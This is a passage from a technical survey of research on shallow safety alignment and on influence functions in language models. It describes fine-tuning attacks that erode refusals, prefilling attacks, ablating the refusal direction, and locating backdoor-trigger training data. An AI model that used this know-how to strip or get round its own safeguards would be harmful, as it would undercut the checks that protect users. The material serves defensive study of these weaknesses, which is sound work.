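These experiments change the response a finished model is writing, so they show that the response's opening words matter at run time. They don't show which training tokens taught the model to refuse, or that it learned nothing about safety at later positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. Even deep into a response, the model's activations at the inserted marker clearly separated harmful from harmless content, while its activations at the last ordinary token did not.

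### Gradient norms during fine-tuning

In their first fine-tuning experiment, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At the start of fine-tuning, the loss and gradient norm were much higher on the first few response tokens than on the rest. The fine-tuned model's predictions also moved furthest from the original model's at those positions. The high norms are expected, because a model that nearly always starts with "I cannot" gives any other opening a low probability, and low-probability tokens have large gradients.

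The first few tokens also had the largest gradient norms when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on two harmless datasets, Samsum, which contains summaries of chat conversations, and SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. The researchers attributed this to how the responses begin. The model usually opens its answers to ordinary requests with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the training responses start directly with the summary or the query, so the model gives their first tokens a low probability.

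| Fine-tuning data | ASR before | After 10 steps | After more than 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Create Context | 1.5% | 13.6% | 14.9% |
| Samsum | 1.5% | 22.1% | 25.5% |

Between 85% and 90% of the increase in attack success rate came in the first ten steps, when the gradient norms on the opening tokens were largest. Qi and colleagues hypothesise that these large updates also disrupt the model's refusals, which begin at the same positions. The timing is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence about particular tokens because the model is also learning the rest of the new task in those ten steps.

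Qi and colleagues also tested the idea by changing how the model learns from its opening tokens. Their constrained training method multiplies each token's gradient by a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the token's probability rises above its value in the original model. A constant, β, sets how fast the weight shrinks. When a token is ten times as probable as it was in the original model, the weight is 0.89 for β = 0.1 and 0.02 for β = 2. They used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones.

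They normally combined this constraint with a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Every weight is still 1 at the start, so without the warm-up the first steps would be the same as in ordinary training. Separate runs of Llama-2-7B-Chat allow a comparison of the constraint and the warm-up. The figures are final ASRs.

| Training method | Harmful examples | Samsum | SQL Create Context |
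|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 88.9% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Ordinary SFT, with warm-up | 89.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Weak constraint on all tokens, with warm-up | 86.2% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Strong constraint on first five tokens, no warm-up | 29.1% | 23.1% | 2.0% |
| Strong constraint on first five tokens, with warm-up | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |

For the harmful examples, the table gives good evidence that the opening tokens matter. The third and last rows differ only in the strength of the constraint on the first five tokens, and the ASR falls from 86.2% to 4.6% between them. No run applies the strong constraint only to later tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would also work.

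On the harmless Samsum data, the warm-up alone lowered the ASR from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the model learned to summarise just as well. Adding the constraint that protects the first five tokens made almost no further difference, and the constraint without the warm-up did not lower the ASR. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety gain in these experiments comes from the constraint, which is true of the harmful examples but not of Samsum.

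A warm-up shrinks the early updates from every token without changing the training text. The result therefore supports the hypothesis's claim that large early steps weaken refusal, but it doesn't show whether the opening tokens or the others caused the damage in those steps. It also means that the same text, with the same surprising first words, can weaken refusal badly or hardly at all depending on the learning rate. The model may matter too. Fine-tuning Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on Samsum, at a quarter of the learning rate, raised its ASR only from 1.8% to 2.0%.

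*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that dropping the loss on the first five response tokens improves safety, but that predictions for later tokens also shift towards those of a less safe model.

### Why gradients might concentrate early

Qi and colleagues measured gradient norms while a chat model was losing its refusals. For the safety training that created those refusals, they could only measure the KL divergence between the finished models, because Meta has not published its safety training data. Two later papers try to explain why safety training itself would change the opening tokens most.

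Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, attribute the weaker training signal at later tokens to the order in which language models process text. They argue that a later token depends on a longer context, so its signal gets diluted on the way through the attention layers, while early tokens get extra signal because they serve as context for every later prediction. On this account, safety training stops before the model has learned enough at later positions.

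Neither argument explains the measured norms well. The loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers. A long prompt also gives the first response token a long context, so context length can't explain why the opening of a response stands out. Later losses do send gradients back through early positions, as the second argument says. But Bach and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both define the gradient at a position as the gradient of that position's own loss, which leaves those contributions out.

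Bach and colleagues counted base-favoured tokens, those to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. They did not measure gradients by position. After harmful prompts, they found about 45 base-favoured tokens at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth position on, compared with 30 and 25 after harmless prompts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison used a Llama-3.1 base model and a Llama-3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

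They then lowered the score of each base-favoured token while the model was writing, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. The result fits poorly with the theory, because the method works by exaggerating the differences between the chat model and the base model. If safety training had taught the chat model almost nothing at later positions, there would be little difference to exaggerate there.

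Bach and colleagues also trained models to give lower scores to the same tokens. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell in all four models they tested, from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. So further training can improve safety at later positions, but this would be true whatever caused the original weakness.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a more precise explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from the tendency of language models to continue whatever they have begun. If a base model can already complete a refusal after reading "I cannot fulfill", it has little to learn from the rest of the refusal, and training mostly changes the opening.

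They state this as a theorem. Its main assumption is that after some position in the response, the base model gives every training token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. The proof then has three main steps:

1. If one token has nearly all the probability, small changes to the logits barely change the probabilities. The matrix of these sensitivities has a size below √(2ε).
2. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the logits respond to the parameters, each late token's loss gradient has a norm below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε).
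3. A small training step therefore changes the late predictions only slightly, so the assumption still holds afterwards with a slightly larger ε. Repeating the argument covers a fixed number of steps, provided that the learning rate is small enough and the gradients and second derivatives stay bounded.

The theorem implies that the model's predictions at late positions stay close to the base model's. It covers SFT and DPO, a common form of preference training.

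The argument is sound for text that is almost fully predictable, but its numbers don't fit real refusals very well. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models assigned to the tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The averages rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5, which they present as support for a softer version of the assumption. But at a probability of 0.5, the limit in the second step is 2C, and it rules nothing out because no token can have a norm above about 1.41C. An average probability of 0.5 also means that the average gradient norm at the logits is at least 0.5, more than a third of the largest possible value.

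Late tokens could together contribute a large gradient even if each one's norm is small, because there can be hundreds of them. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat that is 325 tokens long. Suppose that the model gave each of the last 320 tokens a probability of 0.99. Under the tighter bound from the logit gradient, √2(1 − p), each could still contribute up to 0.014C, or up to 4.5C in total if their gradients all point in the same direction. That is more than three times the most that any single opening token could contribute. Lyu and colleagues' bound on the combined late gradient also grows with the number of late tokens.

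Lyu and colleagues tested how models continue a response and did not measure gradient norms. In one experiment, they cut off a refusal at a random point, added a short piece of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it each continued without returning to a refusal more than 75% of the time. This supports the idea that models tend to continue an answer once it has begun, even after a long refusal.

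In another experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained two copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat further on refusals of 256 harmful requests. In the first copy's training text, the refusal came straight after the request. In the second's, it came after the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, a method they took from Qi and colleagues. Prefilling attacks of 25 tokens then succeeded 75.3% of the time against the first model and 3.8% of the time against the second. They counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase, which is a crude rule, but it was the same for both models.

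The two versions had the same refusals and differed only in the context before them. So a model can learn a great deal from tokens 50 positions into a response if the context makes those tokens surprising. This fits Lyu and colleagues' theory, since a model would not expect a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer. It is hard to reconcile with the view that later positions get a weak signal simply because they are late.

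*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides similar evidence. It trains a model to write an assessment of the request before a token that records its decision. The KL divergence between the trained model and an unaligned one is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. It isn't unusually high at the first few tokens of the response. The format of the training text therefore seems to determine where safety training changes a model most, and in ordinary refusals the decision comes in the first words.

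### Repeated refusal openings

Labunets derived that if most refusals in a dataset begin with the same word, their gradients in the model's last layer share a common component. He then asked how this repetition affects the way a model represents refusal. In many chat models, the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ along a single direction, called the refusal direction. Someone with access to the model's parameters can remove that direction from its activations as it runs, which makes the model answer requests it would have refused.

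Labunets measures how concentrated a set of gradients is by its stable rank, which is the sum of the gradients' squared lengths divided by the part of that sum that lies along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the gradients lie on one line, and it can be as high as the number of gradients if they are equally long and all perpendicular. If each refusal contributed only a marker for its first word, the stable rank would be 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common first word. It would be 1 if every refusal began with "I", 2 if half did, however varied the other half were, and 16 if sixteen openings were equally common.

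The real gradients also depend on the model's predictions and its internal weights, so Labunets checked whether the effect also occurs in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. He took 80 harmful prompts that the model refused with a response beginning with "I", and paired them with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings, keeping the model's parameters fixed. The stable rank of the gradients rose overall with the number of openings, though it soon levelled off in the last layer. It was about twice as high in layer 7, where removing the refusal direction works well, as in the last layer.

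In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Labunets changed the training text directly. He paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals and trained the model on versions of this dataset in which the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words, each equally common. To keep the models comparable, he stopped each run once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. Models trained on more varied openings had less concentrated refusal activations, and removing the refusal direction reduced their refusals by less. Since only the refusals differed between the datasets, this is fairly good evidence that opening words shape how a model represents refusal.

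The finding is narrow because the gradients come only from the loss on the first response token and the model is small. The attack also requires access to the model's internals, so greater resistance to it does not imply greater resistance to jailbreak prompts. Labunets cautions that stable rank doesn't measure how strongly a direction controls refusal.

The experiment also shows that norms leave out direction, which affects the size of the summed gradient. Suppose 80 gradients all have the same norm. If they point in the same direction, their sum is 80 times as long as each one, but if they are all perpendicular to each other, it is only about 9 times as long.

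### From a large norm to responsibility

Qi and colleagues' constraint experiment shows that the opening tokens of harmful answers matter for a fine-tuning attack. This doesn't establish that a large gradient identifies the responsible tokens in general. In their data, the opening tokens were the first in the response, the most surprising, and the ones that determine whether the model refuses. Any of these properties could explain the large gradients, and the gradient norms can't separate them.

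The harmless datasets show that the gradient norm can be misleading. A database query that starts without a pleasantry has a large gradient on its first token because of its format. The gradient may still weaken refusal, as Qi and colleagues suspect, but its size is not evidence of that. In another test, Labunets took one tiny training step per harmful prompt, using either a refusal or a string of random English words as the target response. In the middle layer where he estimated the refusal direction, the refusals moved the model's activations along that direction on average, while the random words moved them the opposite way. Random words are about as surprising as text can be, so ranking text by gradient norm would probably put them near the top of a search for the source of refusals.

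Selecting tokens by gradient size for other purposes does not involve this mistake. *GMTS* (2026) uses gradient size to select tokens in reinforcement learning for reasoning, and links large gradients to positions where the model is uncertain about the next token. Training on those positions may be useful, but uncertainty has no particular connection with safety.

A token's gradient norm falls as the model learns to predict it, so the ranking of tokens also depends on when researchers measure the norms. Tracking a model throughout training doesn't establish which tokens are responsible for its safety either. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found that a model's confidence in certain "safety tokens" fell together with its safety during harmful fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning may have caused both declines.

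Many small gradients can together matter more than one large gradient. Suppose the first token of a response has a gradient norm of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the behaviour gradient, while 300 later tokens each have a norm of 0.02 and a cosine similarity of 0.3. Projected onto the behaviour gradient, the first token contributes 0.1 and the later tokens contribute 1.8 in total. Yang and colleagues found that improbable tokens dominate updates in reinforcement learning, but they regard the gradients of probable tokens as equally important.

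Qi and colleagues average the gradient norms over examples at each position. Nearly every response has a surprising first token, so a high average there doesn't help someone searching a dataset choose which examples to remove.

Adding gradient direction to the score helps limit the damage fine-tuning does to safety, but perhaps less than one would hope. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models on sets of 100 harmless examples, chosen by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety. In one condition, avoiding the most conflicting examples reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 83.00% to 54.20%. But even the least conflicting sets produced an ASR above 52% in every condition.

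## How accurate influence estimates are in large networks

When researchers remove text and retrain a model, influence scores predict the resulting change well for simple statistical models but often poorly for neural networks. Researchers disagree about how much of the mismatch comes from the scores and how much from the retraining tests.

### What the formula assumes

The influence formula assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies this because its loss curves upwards in every direction. A language model has so many parameters that many different settings fit its fine-tuning data about equally well, and the starting point and the order of the examples determine which one training reaches. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, so a retrained model may differ from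 the original simply because it trained for longer, regardless of which text the researcher removed.

The formula also treats the behaviour as a linear function of the text's weight, extending the slope at full weight down to zero. This is reasonable for removing one example in a million but less so for removing a tenth of a dataset, as Rosser and Lee did.

Finally, researchers must be able to compute the inverse of the curvature matrix. For language models, they have to replace this matrix with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and then approximate that with EK-FAC, and each step moves the score further from the original formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

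### Early tests on small networks and image classifiers

The early evidence for influence functions in deep learning came largely from one image classifier with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether influence estimates were also accurate for other networks. They chose a test example, removed high-scoring training examples one at a time, and trained the finished model a little further without each one. They compared the predicted and actual changes in the test loss using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings agree exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

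The researchers began with a very small network that classifies iris flowers, for which they could calculate the curvature exactly. The correlation was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also had lower correlations. The researchers link the effect of depth to sharper curvature, which makes the straight-line approximation less accurate.

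On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in the smallest network and 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. For a test image with a typical loss, it was 0.82 and 0.19. Within the smallest network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it was much lower for training images with modest scores than for those with the highest scores. Weight decay did not always help, as one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had a correlation of 0.63 with it and 0.73 without it.

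The largest test used ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.2 million images. All correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for the same extra time with no images removed, and the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. This change could easily hide the effect of removing a single image, so the low correlations are little evidence about the scores' accuracy. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of examples instead.

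Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times with different random starting points. They found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, and point out that the earlier paper reported no statistical tests. They also criticise how researchers check the scores. In one comparison, two networks both had a Spearman correlation of about 0.85, even though one network's predictions were close to the true changes and the other's were far off. When they trained a finished MNIST network further, the test loss jumped around instead of settling, so the "true" effect of removing an example depended on when they stopped.

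The criticism of Spearman correlation does not support the scores, because the example shows that the correlation can be too high. The criticism of retraining is stronger and is consistent with the ImageNet results. But the scores also did badly on larger networks in the new experiments. Of the networks that Epifano and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, only the smallest one, on MNIST, had a significant correlation. They conclude that there is no evidence that the scores are inaccurate, but a flawed test can't show that they are accurate either.

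### The question that influence scores answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the source of the mismatch by changing the retraining procedure step by step until it resembled what the formula calculates. They made three changes:

1. They started from the finished model instead of a random starting point.
2. They added a penalty for moving the parameters away from their finished values, which is equivalent to damping.
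3. They replaced the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data. The finished model has a penalty of zero, so it sits at a minimum even if training stopped early.

The straight-line approximation and the inexact calculation of the inverse curvature still cause error after these three changes. Both errors were small in most of the networks tested, and the three changes accounted for most of the mismatch. In a two-layer language model, replacing the training loss caused the largest part of the mismatch.

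The modified procedure defines what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. If ε is the extra weight on a text, the new parameters θ are those that minimise

**average D(θ, θ₀) + ε · loss of the text + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²**

Here θ₀ stands for the finished model's parameters and λ for the damping. D is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the predictions on a training example have moved. For the usual language-model loss, D equals the KL divergence between the finished model's predictions and the new ones.

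The researchers removed 20 random MNIST images one at a time and calculated the Pearson correlation between the influence scores and the results of three procedures. Pearson correlation takes into account the sizes of the changes as well as their order.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
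| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction could arise by chance, so the first two columns show little sign of a relationship, while the last column shows a strong one. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer a different question and are not inherently fragile. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped Gauss-Newton score is the exact answer to this modified question, rather than an approximate answer to the classical one. Grosse and colleagues use the same damped matrix, so their scores for large language models have the same meaning.

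A positive score for refusal therefore predicts that pushing the finished model towards a text, while holding its other predictions steady, would make refusals more probable. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. The prediction is less useful to a developer who wants to delete text before training, because the finished model has already learned from the text and the penalty D discourages it from moving away from what it learned, while deletion produces a model that never learned from the text. The mismatch also grows when researchers remove many examples at once, because the straight-line approximation gets worse and retraining from scratch is more likely to reach a different solution.

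### Tests on chat models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of LoRIF, tested influence scores on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned with LoRA. They compared plain gradient dot products, two methods that add a curvature correction (LiSSA and DataInf), and RepSim, which compares the model's internal activations on two texts instead of gradients.

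In the task most similar to finding the sources of unsafe behaviour, they fine-tuned each model on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones from Alpaca. They then checked how often the top-ranked training example for a harmful response was one of those 20.

| Method | Llama, 20 harmless | Llama, 60 harmless | Llama, 230 harmless | Mistral, 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
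| LiSSA | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 21.2% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 96.0% |

The harmful examples were clearly responsible as a group. Llama's attack success rate was 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful and harmless ones. When the mixture had 230 harmless examples, a random pick would be harmful 8% of the time. Two of the methods picked a harmful example less than 1% of the time on Llama, which suggests a systematic bias towards harmless text. One possible cause is the preference for short responses that Xia and colleagues found in uncorrected dot products.

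RepSim was also less successful than it appears in the table. It nearly always ranked a harmful example first, but with 230 harmless examples, only 51.3% of its top 20 were harmful for Llama and 16.1% for Mistral. A developer who deleted the top 20 from the Mistral data would have left most of the harmful text in place.

In another task, Li and colleagues counted how often the top-ranked example belonged to the same class as the test example. For Llama, the classes matched 33.2% of the time with DataInf on sentences labelled by emotion, 39.0% on grammatical transformations and 99.0% on arithmetic problems. With RepSim, the figures were 88.5%, 100% and 100%. When the researchers retrained the models on the examples each method selected, RepSim's selections produced better models on the first two datasets, and all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. The last task was to find training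 examples that shared a backdoor trigger, a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour. On Llama, the gradient-based methods succeeded 72% to 73% of the time with one trigger in the data and 26% to 43% of the time with five. RepSim still reached 100% with five triggers.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for these failures, one of which is error in the curvature. They argue that if the loss is flat in most directions, the damped inverse is close to the identity matrix divided by λ, so the score is a rescaled dot product. Their results fit this, since LiSSA and the plain dot product usually performed almost identically.

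However, the argument doesn't show that curvature is unimportant. In a direction with curvature 0.9 and damping 0.1, the damped inverse is 1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 1, while the approximation gives 1/0.1 = 10. There may be few such directions, but they matter most because the Gauss-Newton matrix combines the same derivatives that produce the training gradients, so those gradients have no component in the directions where the matrix is flat. The experiments therefore test only two approximations at particular damping levels, and how well scores with accurate curvature would do remains unknown.

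The second reason they give is uncertain convergence. As fine-tuning went on, the accuracy of the gradient-based methods stayed low and unstable while RepSim's stayed high. A developer using these gradient-based methods would not know which checkpoint to trust.

Third, changes in the parameters may not track changes in behaviour. Llama's parameters moved a distance of 0.13 whether Li and colleagues trained it on harmful or harmless data, but the attack success rate changed by 90.71 percentage points with the harmful data and 0.24 with the harmless data. However, influence scores depend on the direction of a move as well as its length. The parameters did reflect the difference in training, since the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, which is about √2 times 0.13, the distance expected if the moves were perpendicular.

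The models trained on harmful and on mixed data also support the argument. They were 0.16 apart, but their attack success rates differed by only 0.47 points, so quite different parameter changes can remove refusal about equally well.

### Controlled tests in pretraining

Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same class should be the most influential. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked a similar assumption by retraining. For a given property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, they trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without the sentences that contained it. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then tested whether the influence scores identified the removed sentences.

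The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers compared GradSim, TrackStar, K-FAC and BM25. GradSim measures gradient alignment with compressed and normalised gradients. TrackStar estimates curvature from correlations between gradients. K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction, and BM25 is a standard search method that compares words. To isolate the property, the researchers took each sentence's influence on the correct version of the test sentence and subtracted its influence on an incorrect version.

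The accuracy of the gradient methods varied widely between properties. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. The best results for other properties were 51% for certain questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negative, 30% for reflexives such as "himself", and 35% and 26% for facts in the two corpora. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 found reflexives perfectly and matched the best gradient method on the questions, but did worse on the rest.

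Many of the other high-ranked sentences were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten in the Wikipedia-trained models mentioned only one of the two relevant names, and 19% mentioned both. Filtering had lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, so the removed sentences were not the only source of that knowledge. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed at each training size, and their retraining confirms only that the removed sentences matter as a set.

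In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 67-million-parameter models on Wikipedia text and used EK-FAC to score each sentence for its effect on 15 grammatical phenomena. After setting aside sentences that contained a phenomenon, they removed the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained to test the effect of removing them.

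Removing sentences chosen by influence score reduced accuracy on new test sentences more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The drop was larger for all 15 phenomena and all five random starting points, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect. This is good evidence that influence scores can find groups of text whose removal matters, including text that a word search would miss. But the models were small and trained for up to 40 passes over the data, so they were probably closer to a minimum of the loss than most language models. Dai and colleagues treat the scores as the trained model's response to extra weight on a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do.

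### Better curvature and differentiating through training

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate curvature estimates consistently produced more accurate influence scores in small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits. Most of the loss in accuracy came from K-FAC's estimates of the curvature along each direction, which EK-FAC corrects in its last step. Sindlinger and colleagues applied that step to compressed gradients in their language models and saw no clear benefit.

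Hong and colleagues also describe ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and iteratively refines the inverse-curvature calculation. It improved accuracy across several network types. Better curvature estimates can reduce the solver error identified by Bae and colleagues, but the scores still estimate the effect of a small change to the trained model.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence without curvature matrices or the assumption that training reached a minimum. A training run is a sequence of calculations, so MAGIC can differentiate the final model's output with respect to the weight of each training example. It starts from the gradient of the output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through the run. At each step it records the contribution of the examples used there, then carries the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up an example's contributions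 gives the exact slope for that run. The only remaining assumption is that the output changes in a straight line as the example's weight changes.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom repeatedly removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, which they fine-tuned with LoRA. On Gemma, EK-FAC and another established method did no better than chance. MAGIC became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%.

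Each test output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many outputs at once, using compressed gradients. Refusal can be measured as a single average log-probability over many requests, so one pass could be enough.

Long training runs are a more serious obstacle. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to an 86-million-parameter model trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every step of the backward pass. Over 30,518 steps, this multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was then only about 0.2, which was not distinguishable from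 chance.

Correlations were much higher for short stretches of training. In a 152-million-parameter model, they were between 0.86 and 0.99 for four stretches of 100 steps, while plain dot products at a single checkpoint gave correlations close to zero. In the smaller model, the correlation for a stretch of 400 steps was −0.08, although the researchers had also changed the batch size. The Gemma result suggests that influence may be easier to estimate in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, but a high correlation on a short run does not guarantee one on a long run.

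### Accounting for random seeds

MAGIC predicts what would have happened in one particular run, with the same starting point and data order. Lee and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01 to 0.09) between its rankings of individual text blocks across runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. Patterns for whole types of text did persist across runs. Blocks of worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common as expected among both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. When the researchers deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion.

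This matters for safety because a developer who removes text usually wants a dataset that produces safer models in general. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging predictions over seeds for this purpose. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) go further in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* and try to predict how removing an example changes the whole range of outcomes across training runs. An example could leave the average attack success rate almost unchanged but make the results much more variable, so that an occasional run is very unsafe.

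Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has no single minimum. This may explain why the scores sometimes work in neural networks. Their demonstrations use small regression problems and MNIST. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies a related method to large language models. The method considers a range of parameter settings near the finished model and doesn't need the inverse curvature.

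### Why refusal is harder

Developers often train refusal with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The influence formula assumes a fixed dataset, but here the model produces its own training text. Suppose an early prompt about lock-picking makes the model slightly more likely to refuse. The model will then write more refusals to later harmful prompts, and the grader will reward those as well. Much of the early prompt's effect may come through these later responses, but an influence score computed on the saved text treats them as fixed.

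*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that attribution should include a training example's effect on future data. If the grader is a trained model, its training examples can also affect refusal without appearing in the chat model's training text. Preference training on a fixed set of response pairs, as in DPO, avoids the problem of changing data, but the other assumptions still fail.

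The scores also need a smooth stand-in for the refusal rate, and a good one is hard to find. For grammar, Dai and colleagues used the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect sentences as their stand-in, and gave more weight to pairs on which the model was unsure. This works well for comparing two sentences, but a model can refuse in thousands of ways, and a jailbreak may succeed only after several paragraphs.

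The log-probability of a particular refusal can change without any change in how often the model refuses. Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request with "I" 90% of the time and "Sorry" 5% of the time, and both always lead to refusals. If new training changes these figures to 50% and 45%, the log-probability of "I" falls by 0.59, but the model still refuses 95% of the time. An influence score based on "I can't help with that" would count the new text as harmful to refusal. Researchers could instead estimate the gradient of the refusal rate by sampling many responses and judging each one, but the estimate would be noisy and take a lot of compute. The mismatch between log-probability and refusal rate may be one reason Luo and colleagues got weak results from reweighting examples.

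### Errors in scores for single tokens

Relative to the effect, errors are likely to be larger for a single token than for a document. Suppose a document has 300 tokens, each with a true effect of 1 and an independent random error of typical size 5 in its estimate. The document's total effect is 300 with an error of about 87, so its estimated sign is almost certainly right. The estimated sign for any one token is right only about 58% of the time. Errors that all the tokens share, such as a mistake in the behaviour gradient, wouldn't average out over the document.

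Curvature approximations may add to the problem. Hong and colleagues point out that K-FAC can't represent inputs that produce large activations and large error signals together. An unexpected refusal after an unusual request could be such a case. EK-FAC corrects only part of the resulting error. Normalising the gradients creates a different bias. Sindlinger and colleagues found that 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as a place and a date, which they attribute to normalisation giving very short texts too much weight. This bias could also affect token-level estimates, because a single token is the shortest possible text.

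The effect of one token is also too small to measure by retraining. If the responses in Tulu 3 averaged 300 tokens, one token would account for about one part in 280 million of the training loss, far less than the noise from a change of seed. A practical test would drop the loss on large random sets of tokens, retrain, and compare the results with the sums of the token scores. The accuracy studies described here instead removed whole examples, sentences or, in Lee and colleagues' study, blocks of 512 tokens. The closest evidence is the test on invented facts in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, which suggests that token scores contain some useful information but involved no retraining.

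## Tests in which the harmful training examples are already known

Nobody knows which examples in an ordinary training set caused a particular harmful answer, so researchers often plant a few harmful examples in clean data. They fine-tune a model on the mixture and score every training example against harmful answers to new requests. If the scores work, the planted examples should rank first. This check needs only one training run, while comparing scores with models retrained on random subsets can take hundreds.

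### Measuring a ranking

The simplest measure is precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked examples that are harmful. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. The area under the precision-recall curve (auPRC) is roughly the precision at k averaged over the ranks where harmful examples appear.

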